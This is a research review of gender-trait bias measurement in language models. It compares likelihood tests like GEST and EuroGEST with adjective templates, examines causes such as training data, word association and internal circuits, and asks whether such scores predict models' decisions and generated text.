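This difference could explain the disagreement only if the adjective scores for Llama contained a contrast that the researchers did not look for, which can be checked in their published figures. The loss differences (masculine minus feminine) range from 0.04 to 0.09 across all nine dimensions and average 0.064, so every dimension leans slightly towards women. The table compares six of the dimensions with the most similar stereotypes in GEST. A positive number in the third column means that the trait leans further towards women than the average trait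 does.

| Dimension | Loss difference | Distance from average | Related stereotype | Expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.06 | 0.00 | Women are empathetic and caring | Women |
| Agreeableness | 0.06 | 0.00 | Women are gentle, kind and submissive | Women |
| Extraversion | 0.07 | +0.01 | Women are social | Women |
| Order | 0.04 | −0.02 | Women are neat and diligent | Women |
| Emotional stability | 0.05 | −0.01 | Women are emotional and irrational | Men |
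| Resourcefulness | 0.09 | +0.03 | Men are self-confident | Men |

The contrasts are tiny, and the two largest are the opposite of what was expected. Order, which includes "tidy" and "clean", leans least towards women, and resourcefulness, which includes "confident" and "courageous", leans most towards them. Extraversion and emotional stability lean in the expected direction, but rounding could account for most of the difference.

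On EuroGEST's scale, a loss difference of 0.04 corresponds to a masculine score of 0.490, and one of 0.09 to 0.478. Even between these two extremes, the rate would be only 1.03, so changing the comparison would not have made the adjective result stereotypical.

### The effect of averaging over tokens

The loss differences are probably averages per token, which makes them look smaller than the ratios in GEST. If a typical trait sentence has seven tokens, the range of 0.05 between the lowest and highest dimensions adds up to 0.35 for the whole sentence. That is a factor of 1.4, larger than the average contrast of 1.21 in GEST.

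Conversely, a factor of 1.21 is 0.19 in natural logarithms, or 0.027 per token when averaged over seven tokens, which is hard to see in figures with two decimal places. Averaging is therefore a good explanation for the small adjective scores. Even if Llama associated traits with gender about as strongly as the models in GEST did, the published differences would still look negligible.

Averaging is a worse explanation for their pattern. It changes the ranking of the traits only if the sentences for each trait differ in length. The trait of order does include long words, such as "self-controlled" and "self-denying". But an extra token would lower an average of 0.064 by only about 0.01, and it would not explain why resourcefulness scores so high.

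Averaging would affect EuroGEST even more if its code divided by every token, because its sentences are longer. With 12 tokens per sentence, the average ratios from GEST would give a stereotype rate of only about 1.01. Whether averaging separates the two tests therefore depends on how EuroGEST's code divides.

### What each test counts as bias

In the adjective test, a difference counts only if it is significant and explains at least 1% of the variation in the scores. GEST and EuroGEST have no minimum, so any stereotype rate above 1 counts as stereotypical. These different thresholds alone don't show that the tests found similar effects.

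But the GEST result would probably pass the stricter rule. A rough calculation from the confidence intervals for Pythia 12B suggests that whether a stereotype is male or female explains about 10% of the variation in the sentences' log ratios, which is around the border between a small and a medium effect. The share is this high because GEST compares the same two words after every sentence, so little else can vary.

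The adjective test compares losses across 94 gendered word pairs, ranging from "father" and "mother" to "marquis" and "marchioness", and rarer words have higher losses. The neo-pronoun results give an idea of how much this matters, since loss differences of about 1.5 had effect sizes of 0.15 to 0.26. If each gendered word appears in a similar number of sentences and the weights make little difference, the remaining standard deviation is about 0.66 per token.

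With that much variation, a difference between men and women would have to reach about 0.13 per token to explain 1% of it. Over seven tokens, that would make one version of the sentence about 2.5 times as probable as the other. An association as strong as those in GEST would fall far below this threshold. So the threshold matters, but mainly because the scores are so noisy.

The absence of bias in the adjective test is therefore weak evidence that Llama has no gendered associations with character, because it rules out mainly large ones.

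### Adjectives and written sentences

The tests disagree partly because they cover different characteristics. The nine trait dimensions include empathy and neatness but not beauty, leadership, strength or toughness, which produced some of the strongest associations in EuroGEST. The models could have strong stereotypes about appearance and leadership and much weaker ones about personality.

This cannot be the full explanation, because Pythia 12B also distinguishes between character stereotypes, such as rational men and emotional women. But a GEST sentence contains more clues to gender than a single adjective does. In "My father is kind", only "kind" could affect the score. In one of the GEST sentences about beauty, the speaker feels gorgeous in make-up, and a model can favour "she" because of the make-up alone.

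Pikuliak and colleagues tested whether family and relationship topics affect the results by picking out 166 sentences that express male stereotypes but contain words such as "child", "family" or "partner". In generative models, the average ratio for these sentences was 0.96, the same as for female stereotypes and well below the 1.16 for male stereotypes in general. Mentioning children apparently shifts the ratio toward the feminine, even in a sentence about a man who provides for them.

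The researchers say this does not disprove their results, which is fair, since family words occur in only 166 of the 1,993 sentences about men. But other topics could have similar effects. Sentences about being neat often mention laundry and bed linen, and sentences about being professional mention companies and surgery. These words could produce much of the contrast without any link between women and tidiness itself.

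GEST is also more likely to produce strong results because the translators wrote its sentences to express stereotypes. Many of the adjectives, such as "thrifty" and "reflective", have no obvious connection with gender, so the average effect across them will be weaker.

Another difference is that people describe themselves in GEST, while someone else describes them in the templates. Novels and interviews may contain many women who say they are emotional, even if writers call men and women emotional about equally often.

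The two designs probably disagree because of a combination of these factors. Averaging and the varied list of gendered words would hide an association of the size found in GEST, and the sentences in GEST contain clues that single adjectives lack. The comparison between traits explains the least, because the published figures show no stereotypical pattern even after that change.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

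A researcher could test these explanations by swapping the materials of the two tests and running both on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The simplest step is to put all 82 trait adjectives into GEST's frame, as in "I am kind," followed by "he said" or "she said". The score would be the ratio of the two pronouns' probabilities. Pikuliak and colleagues give "I am emotional" as an example of a suitable sentence.

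The second step is to put GEST sentences into the form of the adjective test, for example "My father wanted to see more data" and "My mother wanted to see more data", and score only the words after "father" or "mother". The original adjective templates would be scored the same way. All four combinations should use a few common gendered pairs, with the full list of 94 as a separate condition.

The researcher could then calculate sums and averages from the same model output, and apply the same statistics to everything. The possible results point to different explanations:

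| Result | Likely reason for the disagreement |
|---|---|
| Adjectives show stereotypical contrasts in their original templates once the score covers only the adjective | The whole-sentence average hid them |
| The contrasts pass the R² threshold with common pairs but not with all 94 | Varied gendered words made the test too noisy |
| Adjectives show contrasts only when the speaker describes himself or herself | The frame matters |
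| GEST sentences show contrasts in both frames, and adjectives in neither | The written sentences contain additional clues |

If the last result occurred, the next step would be to separate a sentence's topic from the trait it describes. Each GEST sentence would be paired with one that covers the same topic but shows the opposite trait. For example, "I washed my sheets every week" could be paired with "I left my sheets dirty for months". If both sentences made "she" more likely by the same factor, the model would be associating women with sheets. If the first sentence had a clearly stronger effect, the model would be associating women with tidiness as well.

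## What produces the differences: training text, word association and gender knowledge

A model may give "kind" a higher probability after "she is" than after "he is" because writers call women kind more often than they call men kind. Or it may have learned a looser association, such as that "kind" and words for women tend to occur in the same passages, whoever the adjective describes. A likelihood test gives the same score in both cases, so researchers have looked for the cause by comparing models with their training data, varying what a sentence says about the person, examining the network's internals and retraining models on altered text.

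### Counting words in the training data

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) makes an unusually direct comparison between training data and a model. LAION-400M is a collection of about 400 million captioned web images that researchers have used to train versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. Girrbach and colleagues trained a classifier to label the people in the images as male or female. For each of 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they calculated how often captions containing the word belonged to images of women rather than men. They then measured whether CLIP placed the word closer to images of women or of men.

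The two measures correlated at 0.75 to 0.84, depending on the images used for the CLIP measurement. The share of women in the data therefore accounts for 57% to 71% of the variation between words. The result for Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on similar data, was about 64%.

The link was much weaker for personality, where Girrbach and colleagues report a low but positive correlation across 42 trait words. So few words can't give a precise estimate, and the correlation may be low because adjectives often describe things other than people. For example, "warm" in a caption may describe a coat. A better count would include only sentences in which the adjective describes a man or a woman. Researchers could make such a count in BERT's training text for the trait words that Shrestha and colleagues tested. CLIP doesn't assign probabilities to sentences, so results from CLIP are only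 indirect evidence about likelihood tests.

A correlation across words also doesn't explain why a model leans towards one gender overall. Most of the trait words leaned male in both the data and CLIP. Among the social roles, even words that appeared about equally often with men and women tended to lean male in CLIP. The masked models showed a similar general shift towards one gender.

Direct counts also miss indirect links. "Compassionate" might rarely appear near "she" but often appear near "nurse", a word that often appears near "she". Girrbach and colleagues mention such links as a further cause that they did not measure. These links could help explain why Belem and colleagues found gender preferences even in sentences whose words had little direct link to gender.

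Word counts alone can't explain the masked models' scores either. BERT-base and BERT-large learned from the same text but lean in opposite directions, so the difference must come from the models or their training.

### What later training changes

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) follows one model, OLMo 3, through several stages of training. OLMo 3 is suitable for this because its developers publish the training data and the intermediate versions. The researchers asked four versions of the 7-billion-parameter model to write stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the worker's gender. A second model then identified the worker's gender in each story.

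The odds of a female worker were 2.31 times the base model's after training on instructions with example answers. They rose to 2.77 times after training on preferred and rejected answers, and to 3.14 times after training on tasks with checkable solutions. The example answers do not seem to explain this increase, since their text had only a 7.7% surplus of female words and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men.

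Part of the first increase may come from the prompts, because the base model continued a first-person description while the later versions followed an instruction. The three later versions received the same prompt, so a difference in prompts can't explain the further rise from 2.31 to 3.14.

The base model's occupational stereotypes persisted throughout. Training seems to have shifted occupations in general towards women without removing the differences between occupations. If traits behave similarly, instruction tuning could change the direction of a trait's score but leave its position relative to other traits much the same. Gadhia and colleagues also cite Thaler and colleagues, who found that the base version of an earlier OLMo model exaggerated the links between gender and occupation in its training text. A model's score therefore does not reliably measure the text either.

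### When a word only has to be nearby

Given the opening "He likes yellow. He works as", a language model may continue with "school bus driver". Researchers call this effect semantic leakage, in which a word in the prompt makes related words more likely even though the prompt word is irrelevant to the question. One interpretation is that the model infers the job from the person's tastes, since someone who likes yellow might enjoy driving a yellow bus.

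Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this interpretation by dividing the information between two people, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". They compared each answer with one given without the first sentence, and counted how often mentioning koalas brought the answer closer in meaning to koalas. With two different people, the rate was well above the 50% expected by chance for all nine models, and for four of them it was higher than when both sentences were about the same person.

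The researchers then applied the idea to gender. They collected 124 things with a stereotypical gender, such as a cosmetics store, hunting and mechanical engineering, and 21 neutral ones, such as a coffee shop. Each appeared in two kinds of sentence, with four wordings of each:

| Condition | Example | Control sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: the person engages with the thing | Someone shopped at a cosmetics store. | Someone shopped at some store. |
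| Indirect: the thing is only nearby | Someone walked past a cosmetics store. | Someone was walking down the street. |

After each sentence, they added up the probabilities of "she" and "female" as the next token, and did the same for "he" and "male". The score is a change in log-odds:

shift = log [P(female) / P(male)] after the sentence − log [P(female) / P(male)] after its control

They reversed the sign for male things, so a positive shift always means a move towards the stereotype. They could use this measure only for base models, because instruction-tuned models gave these tokens almost no probability at that point.

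| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct shift | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Indirect shift | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Indirect as a share of direct | 92% | 88% | 78% | 63% | 81% |

On average, shopping at the store or doing the job multiplied the odds of the stereotypical gender by about 2.2, while only walking past the store or hearing about the job multiplied them by about 1.9. The indirect connection shifted the odds in the stereotypical direction for 119 of the 124 things, compared with 111 for the direct one.

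The average shift for female things was 1.25 in the direct condition and 0.91 in the indirect one, compared with about 0.4 in both for male things. Part of this gap comes from the controls. Neutral things in the indirect condition also moved the odds slightly towards women, by 0.11 to 0.23, which inflates the female figures and lowers the male ones. The averages in the table combine both directions, so this error largely cancels out.

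Some of the indirect sentences may still contain real information about the person. People who see an online advertisement for a cosmetics store are probably more often women, because advertisers choose their audience, so the 81% figure could overstate the effect of a word's mere presence. But waiting for a bus in front of the store is much weaker evidence about a person, and liking koalas is no evidence of what somebody else eats.

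The experiment implies that if "kind" is more probable after "my mother is" than after "my father is", the word "mother" alone may produce the difference, even if the model does not attribute kindness to the mother. A researcher could check this by comparing the probability of "kind" in "My mother's neighbour is kind" and "My father's neighbour is kind". If the gap were almost as large as the original one, the test would mostly be measuring word association.

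Chen and colleagues tested shops, occupations, activities, sports, academic fields and life priorities, so applying their result to traits is an inference. A shop can be part of the scene, but an adjective has to describe something. The grammar usually makes clear what it describes, and models may use this information well. Chen and colleagues also chose items with a clear gender stereotype, whereas many trait words, such as "thorough", have little or none.

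The Dutch BERT model that Klein and colleagues trained provides some evidence that word association can outweigh a direct statement of a person's gender. Its representation of a job title matched the gender stated in the sentence far more often when the job was stereotypical for that gender.

### Stereotypes and factual knowledge of gender

A trait test also relies on the model's knowledge that "niece" is feminine and "nephew" masculine. Veloso and Schütze (2026) call this factual gender in *GKnow* and contrast it with stereotypical gender, as when a model predicts "she" for a nurse or "female" for "the nurturing person". They examined whether Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B process the two kinds separately.

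For each type of prediction, the researchers searched for a circuit, a small set of connections within the network that reproduces at least 80% of the model's performance on the task. In Llama, the circuit for predicting gender from a stereotype fully reproduced the model's performance at predicting gender from a pronoun. Circuits for factual tasks also worked well on stereotypical ones.

Some overlap is expected because both tasks end with the model choosing between the same gendered words. Circuits for predicting "male" or "female" recovered an average of 77.2% of performance on other tasks with those answers, compared with 72.9% on tasks that end in a pronoun. This difference is small, so shared answers are unlikely to explain all of the overlap.

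Veloso and Schütze then switched off the 50 neurons, or individual units of the network, that contributed most to stereotypical gender predictions. The table shows the probability Llama gave to each of three answers (for a nurse, "she", "he" and "they") before and after.

| Prompts | Expected gender | Opposite gender | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical, before | 67.7% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| Stereotypical, after | 47.0% | 23.8% | 29.2% |
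| Factual, before | 91.5% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| Factual, after | 79.9% | 12.4% | 7.8% |

The model also became worse at predicting "she" for a woman or a sister. A test that used only the stereotypical prompts would miss this damage and show a success, and Veloso and Schütze warn that many bias tests would miss it too.

The result looks even worse as a ratio of the expected gender's probability to the opposite gender's, which is closer to what a trait test measures. For stereotypical prompts, this ratio fell only from 2.3 to 2.0, because most of the lost probability went to neutral answers. For factual prompts, it fell from 12.8 to 6.5. These ratios are approximate because they come from average probabilities, but they suggest that the intervention weakened factual knowledge at least as much as the stereotype.

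The stereotypical prompts mix occupations with adjectives, so the experiment doesn't isolate traits. But it suggests that a model may also get a low trait score because it hasn't properly learned which words refer to women and which to men. For example, a model that hasn't properly learned that a marchioness is a woman is less likely to treat "marchioness" and "marquis" differently, so it may appear unbiased in those sentences.

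### Abstract words and positive words

Trait words differ in ways that have little to do with personality, and some of these differences are linked to gender. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) compared how concrete or abstract people rate words with how masculine or feminine the words are in 12 language models. The ratings covered about 40,000 words and 63,000 phrases, and the gender measure was each term's position between masculine words such as "he" and feminine words such as "she" in the models' representations.

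In all 12 models, more abstract terms tended to be more strongly associated with men, with an average correlation of −0.17 between masculinity and concreteness. The same pattern appeared in Dutch, Estonian, Chinese and Persian. In word association tasks, both people and language models tended to give more masculine answers to abstract cues.

If "analytical" is more abstract than "tidy", it could therefore be more strongly associated with men without any specific stereotype about analytical people. The effect is probably small in trait tests, which mostly use single words. For single words, the correlation between concreteness and gender association averaged only −0.085, so concreteness explains less than 1% of the variation. The correlation was −0.113 in BERT and −0.026 in RoBERTa.

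Adjectives as a group are abstract but do not lean male, so abstractness is a poor explanation for BERT-large's male lean on all nine dimensions. Abstractness could still affect how the traits rank. Guilbeault and Desikan divided single words into 35 areas of meaning, and in 33 of them the most abstract third of the words leaned further towards men than the most concrete third. Researchers could add concreteness ratings to the statistical model of a trait test to see whether the differences between dimensions change.

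Results corrected for abstractness would be hard to interpret. Guilbeault and Desikan suggest that the stereotypes of rational men and warm women may be examples of a broader link between men and abstraction. If so, removing the effect of abstractness would also remove part of the stereotypes. Their evidence is correlational and doesn't establish whether the stereotypes or the broader link came first.

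How positive a word is may matter more, because the main trait lists contain only positive words. Guilbeault and Desikan found that positive words tend to be more concrete and more feminine. Girrbach and colleagues found that, among image captions in training data with a positive or negative tone, 21% of those for women were negative, compared with 33% of those for men. A list of positive words could therefore lean towards women whatever traits it covers, as most of the masked models' scores do. But this explanation fits RoBERTa-large poorly, because its negative trait words also seem to lean towards women, and it can't explain why BERT-large leans towards men.

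### Retraining on gender-swapped text

Retraining a model on altered text is a stronger test of cause than comparing existing data with existing models. Shrestha and colleagues took RoBERTa-large, which had the strongest trait scores in their study, and trained it further on a gender-swapped version of GAP, a collection of passages containing ambiguous pronouns. After three passes through the text, they repeated the trait test, in which negative scores indicate an association with women.

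| Dimension | Before | After | Reduction in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | −0.70 | −0.31 | 56% |
| Order | −0.30 | 0.00 | about 98% |
| Resourcefulness | −0.74 | −0.14 | 81% |
| Serenity | −1.08 | −0.39 | 64% |
| Extraversion | −0.86 | −0.23 | 73% |
| Agreeableness | −0.77 | −0.20 | 74% |
| Conscientiousness | −0.77 | −0.12 | 84% |
| Emotional stability | −0.26 | +0.03 | 88% |
| Openness | −0.61 | −0.14 | 77% |

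Only serenity still met the researchers' definition of bias, and its effect size fell from medium to small. The experiment is good evidence that the scores depend on patterns that further training can change. It is weaker evidence that a similar imbalance in the original training text produced the scores, because training on new text can lower a score whatever caused it.

The study also has no comparison model trained on the same passages without the swap. Three more passes through any text of this type could change how RoBERTa-large responds to short sentences about people. Training a second copy on the original passages would separate the effect of the extra training from the effect of swapping the genders.

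After retraining, the general shift towards women seems to have shrunk more than the differences between traits. The average over the nine dimensions moved from −0.68 to −0.17, about 75% closer to zero. The gap between serenity and emotional stability, which remained at opposite ends of the ranking, narrowed by about half, from 0.82 to 0.42. Across all nine dimensions, the scores before and after retraining correlate at about 0.89. RoBERTa-large therefore kept much of its original pattern on a smaller scale, even though eight of the nine dimensions now count as unbiased.

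Lower scores could also reflect weaker knowledge of gender, as in Veloso and Schütze's experiment. Shrestha and colleagues report only the trait scores, so it is unclear whether the retrained model still assigns "her" as high a probability after "my mother" as it did before. If it doesn't, some of the improvement comes from losing information that users need.

An association can also remain in a model after a particular test no longer detects it. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed this for word embeddings in 2019. They examined two methods that greatly reduced the measured gender bias of words and found that words with the same stereotype still lay close together. A classifier could still predict from a word's position which gender the word was originally associated with.

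## Whether the scores predict what models write and decide

Any of the steps between a base model's probabilities and what a user of an assistant sees can enlarge or shrink a gender difference. The developer trains the model further to follow instructions, and the company's software adds its own instructions to the user's message. The model may write out its reasoning before it answers. A program then samples words or acts on the most probable answer.

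### From a probability to a decision

Suppose that replacing "he" with "she" raises the log-odds of a "yes" by 0.10. If the probability of "yes" was 0.49, it rises to about 0.515, and a program that acts on the more probable answer changes its decision. If the probability was 0.80, it rises to about 0.816, and the decision stays the same. The number of people affected therefore depends on how many cases are close to the borderline.

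In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) tested six "decision models", language models that return a probability for each permitted answer so software can act on the top one. The main test covered 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, such as granting a loan or a visa, about people who differed only in gender, age and race. Five of the six models gave women significantly better odds than men, by 0.05 to 0.10 in log-odds, but swapping the gender changed the top answer in only 1% to 3.5% of the 3,150 pairs.

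A slight preference matters much more when a model has no other clue to the answer. Havinga also asked who had written a child's phrase that gave no clue to the writer's gender. One model gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59, but "girl" made up 89% of its top answers that named a girl or a boy. When a model has a small but consistent preference for "girl", a program that always takes the top answer would choose it nearly every time, while a chatbot that samples its words would say it roughly as often as the probability suggests.

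Acting only on a model's confident answers doesn't necessarily reduce the share that are stereotypical. Another model named the man or the woman in 347 answers to questions that gave too little evidence to choose between them. Discarding the less confident answers removed 135 of these, and the stereotypical share rose from 76% to 85%.

### Studies that measured both kinds of bias

Researchers call a bias score intrinsic if it comes from a model's representations or probabilities, and extrinsic if it comes from the model's performance on a task. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant et al., 2020) compared scores from the Word Embedding Association Test with unequal error rates in several applications. It found positive correlations only in very restricted settings, and in many cases found no correlation or a negative one.

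Later studies extended the question to masked models. Steed and colleagues (2022) coined the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the idea that biases from pretraining reappear after a model is adapted to a task. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias after Prompting* that most such studies found that the hypothesis fails for masked models after further training. Delobelle and colleagues (2022) also found no significant correlation, and attributed the field's conflicting results to incompatible measures and also to templates and word lists.

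Two studies support the explanation about incompatible measures. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' analysis with the same words in both measurements. The correlation became moderate to high for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but stayed close to zero for detecting hate speech. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a strong correlation from an earlier study disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the intrinsic score came from a different dataset than the task. An intrinsic score seems to predict behaviour mainly when both are measured on nearly the same material.

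Sivakumar and colleagues' own experiment on generative models meets this condition. They used WinoBias sentences, which contain two occupations and a pronoun. They first compared the log probabilities of the two occupations, then asked the model in a multiple-choice question which one the pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated how much more often the model chose it with a male pronoun than with a female one. The scores from the two methods correlated at 0.94 or higher in all four models. Scores from base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model also correlated, at 0.99 for Mistral 7B and 0.98 for Falcon 40B.

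These correlations are good evidence that probabilities show which occupations lean towards which gender, but much weaker evidence about the size of the bias. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22.0% on the probability test to 9.9% on the question, although the pattern across occupations hardly changed. Instructions can also override the pattern. When the researchers began the prompt with reversed stereotypes, such as the claim that all flutists are men, Llama 3 8B's correlation changed from 0.98 to −0.62.

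Recent comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models also disagree about which are more biased. In *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), average bias was higher after instruction tuning in four of five sizes of Qwen 2.5. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers politicians, countries and companies, average bias was lower in the instruction-tuned models (0.346, compared with 0.432 in the base models). The two studies measured different kinds of bias, so neither establishes how instruction tuning affects bias in gendered traits.

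The scores predict behaviour less well when the behaviour looks less like the test. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum et al., 2025) compared standard short tests of gender and occupation with longer text, namely children's bedtime stories, user personas and language-learning exercises. The standard scores did not correlate significantly with the scores for longer text, and the model that was least biased on one was also least biased on the other no more often than chance.

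This doesn't contradict Sivakumar and colleagues, who compared occupations within each model. Most models link nurses with women and carpenters with men, so the order of the occupations can be stable even when the small differences between models are not. A likelihood score may likewise be more useful for finding which traits a model links with women than for choosing between two models.

Tests of behaviour also disagree with each other. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) applied ten tests of occupational gender bias to ten models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Eight tests detected bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance (0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1). In forced choices between candidates, the models mostly favoured women, while their generated text and pronoun resolution tended to follow stereotypes. Some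 of the disagreement is noise, because each test had only 12 to 40 items. But if forced choices and generated text really do lean in opposite directions, no single likelihood score can predict both.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) directly tested whether associations predict decisions in eight recent models. The study examined social class, using Chilean surnames. Models first divided 100 points between levels of status for each surname, then scored applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid who differed only in surname. Seven of the eight models clearly associated elite surnames with higher status than common ones, by up to 62 points. The effect on decisions was close to zero in most of them, and the strength of the association did not reliably predict the size of the effect (r = 0.20, p = 0.63).

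With eight models, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8 would fit this result, so the correlation is weak evidence. The near-zero effects on decisions are more informative, since Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association and treated the two groups almost the same. The applications also contained plenty of relevant evidence, which made a surname less likely to affect the decisions. The models stated their associations as numbers, so the study did not test token probabilities.

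*Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025), however, reports that a prompted version of the Implicit Association Test, developed by Bai and colleagues, does predict models' decisions. That test uses a model's answers to prompts, which are closer to decisions than loss differences are.

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* offers one reason for the weak link. Bias tests usually compare texts that differ in an explicit group marker, and these markers made the groups perfectly distinguishable in the models' internal representations. In realistic text, the separation was only 0.55 to 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. "My father is kind" and "my mother is kind" differ only in such a marker, but few job applications mention gender so prominently.

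### Empathy in Chinese and English

None of these studies examined gendered traits. *LLMs Amplify Gendered Empathy Stereotypes and Influence Major and Career Recommendations* (Dai, Ma and Wu, 2026) comes closest, with a test of empathy. The researchers wrote 12 short descriptions, such as one of a main character who gets upset when someone else cries, and asked six models, including GPT-4o and two from DeepSeek, whether the character was more likely a man or a woman. The models answered 100 times in each language. The researchers also asked 626 people from China and Western countries.

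Dai and colleagues report in the preprint that the models chose "woman" 91% of the time and the people 55%. In English, the gap between models and people ranged from about 22 percentage points for sharing others' emotions to 50 for paying attention to them. In Chinese, it was 28 to 37 points.

This result agrees with those from EuroGEST, where empathy was among the traits most strongly associated with women, and with those for RoBERTa-large. It conflicts with the results for BERT-large, which leaned towards men on empathy, and with the adjective test of Llama 3.1 8B, which found no significant difference. But all 12 descriptions are about empathy, so a model that answers "woman" for any character would also score highly. Without control descriptions, such as one of a character who misses a bus, it is unclear how much of the 91% is due to empathy.

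In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to act as a man or a woman. The models answered "woman" 91% of the time in female roles and 67% of the time in male ones. The researchers interpret this as a stronger stereotype under a female identity, but a model playing a woman may simply default to characters of its assigned gender.

Finally, GPT-4o and DeepSeek's chat model ranked 16 university subjects and 16 careers for a school student. The models themselves rated half of each list as requiring a lot of empathy. The table gives the factor by which describing the student as male or female changed the odds of a higher recommendation, compared with leaving the gender unspecified. These factors are calculated from the published regression coefficients.

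| Language and student | High-empathy subjects | Low-empathy subjects | High-empathy careers | Low-empathy careers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, female | 1.2 | 0.75 | 1.8 | 0.66 |
| English, male | 0.29 | 2.9 | 0.26 | 3.6 |
| Chinese, female | 2.7 | 0.42 | 2.8 | 0.50 |
| Chinese, male | 0.53 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 2.2 |

The differences are large and could affect real students, but beliefs about empathy may not be the cause. The high-empathy careers include nurse and kindergarten teacher, and the low-empathy ones electrician and construction worker, so ordinary occupational stereotypes would produce the same pattern. The comparison between languages only partly supports the empathy explanation. The models chose "woman" more often in English than in Chinese, but the gap between male and female students was larger in English for careers and larger in Chinese for university subjects.

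### Characters, emotions and stories

GenderBench, a collection of gender bias tests, includes *Inventories*, which closely matches a trait test. According to its documentation, *Inventories* asks a model to write a profile of a character for a novel, for example one who "is affectionate" or "is aggressive". The 149 descriptions come from psychological lists of stereotypically male and female traits. A program counts the pronouns in each profile to determine the character's gender. The resulting stereotype rate has a different scale from those in GEST and EuroGEST. It is 0 if male and female traits produce male characters equally often, and 1 if the character's gender always follows the stereotype.

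*GenderBench* (Pikuliak, 2025) reports rates from 0.00 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.32 for Phi-4 across 12 models. The models wrote more female than male characters overall. Like the GEST results, these show modest stereotypes and a general lean towards one gender. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.28, one of the higher rates, although the adjective test found no bias in Llama 3.1 8B. The lists contain only traits with a known stereotype, which probably explains part of the difference.

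Pikuliak's results can also be used to compare how models answer questions about stereotypes with what they write. Two of the tests use the same GEST sentences. In one, the model chooses whether a man, a woman or neither is more likely to say the sentence. In the other, it writes a character with that sentence as a motto. Across the 12 models, the stereotype rates on these two tests correlate at about −0.61, so models that gave more stereotypical answers tended to write less stereotypical characters. The motto test correlates at about 0.85 with another test in which models write characters from lists of traits. With 12 models these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that the type of task can matter more than the sentences in it.

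Emotional stability is a harder case. *Angry Men, Sad Women* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2. The models took the role of a man or a woman and named the main emotion they would feel in each of 7,586 events that real people had reported.

| Emotion | Answers as a man | Answers as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
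| Frustration | 9,419 | 5,990 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |

The links between men and anger and between women and sadness did not match the emotions that men and women reported in the survey, so the researchers attribute them to stereotypes. But telling a model to play a man or a woman encourages stereotyped answers, so the counts may overstate how often it would make these links without that instruction.

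Anger and sadness both suggest low emotional stability, so if a model links one with men and the other with women, the two associations could cancel out in a trait test's emotional stability score. The same could happen with the different aspects of extraversion. GenderBench's version of the emotion test, a multiple-choice question, found much smaller differences in 2025, with normalised scores of 0.02 to 0.08. Because the format changed, it is hard to tell how much the models themselves have improved.

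Texts that models write under a persona only partly agree with the likelihood results. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, six models wrote 23,400 short texts, such as lesson plans and reports, as workers in 50 Indian occupations. The researchers measured whether each text was closer to stereotypically male or female language. Personas defined by emotionality moved the texts towards female language, as the stereotype suggests. Those defined by agreeableness moved them towards male language, although the study's list of female-coded words includes "cooperative" and "empathetic".

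This also conflicts with the study's summary, which reports that socially desirable traits reduce the male lean, possibly because the prompts described both high and low levels of each trait, while the main results give one effect per trait. If the researchers pooled the two levels, the effect for agreeableness would include texts by disagreeable personas. The score also depends only on the most strongly gendered sentence of each text. The result is therefore weak evidence that models link agreeableness with men.

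### Trait words and decisions in research on dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) studied trait-word probabilities and decisions in the same models. They adapted the matched guise technique, in which listeners hear one person speak in two dialects and judge the speaker's personality each time, without knowing it is the same person. They put texts in African American English and Standardized American English into frames such as "A person who says ... is" and compared the probabilities the models gave to adjectives from psychological studies of ethnic stereotypes.

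Texts in African American English made strongly negative adjectives more probable, although the same models gave much more favourable descriptions when a prompt mentioned Black people openly. In hypothetical decisions based on the same texts, the models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them of crimes and sentence them to death.

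The study varies only the dialect a person writes in, and the prompt never states the person's race. Gender tests usually state gender openly, with a pronoun, a noun or a name. Models trained to be careful about openly mentioned groups may react differently to the two kinds of cue, so the result can't be assumed to hold for gender. The parallel between adjectives and decisions also doesn't show that the adjectives caused the decisions.

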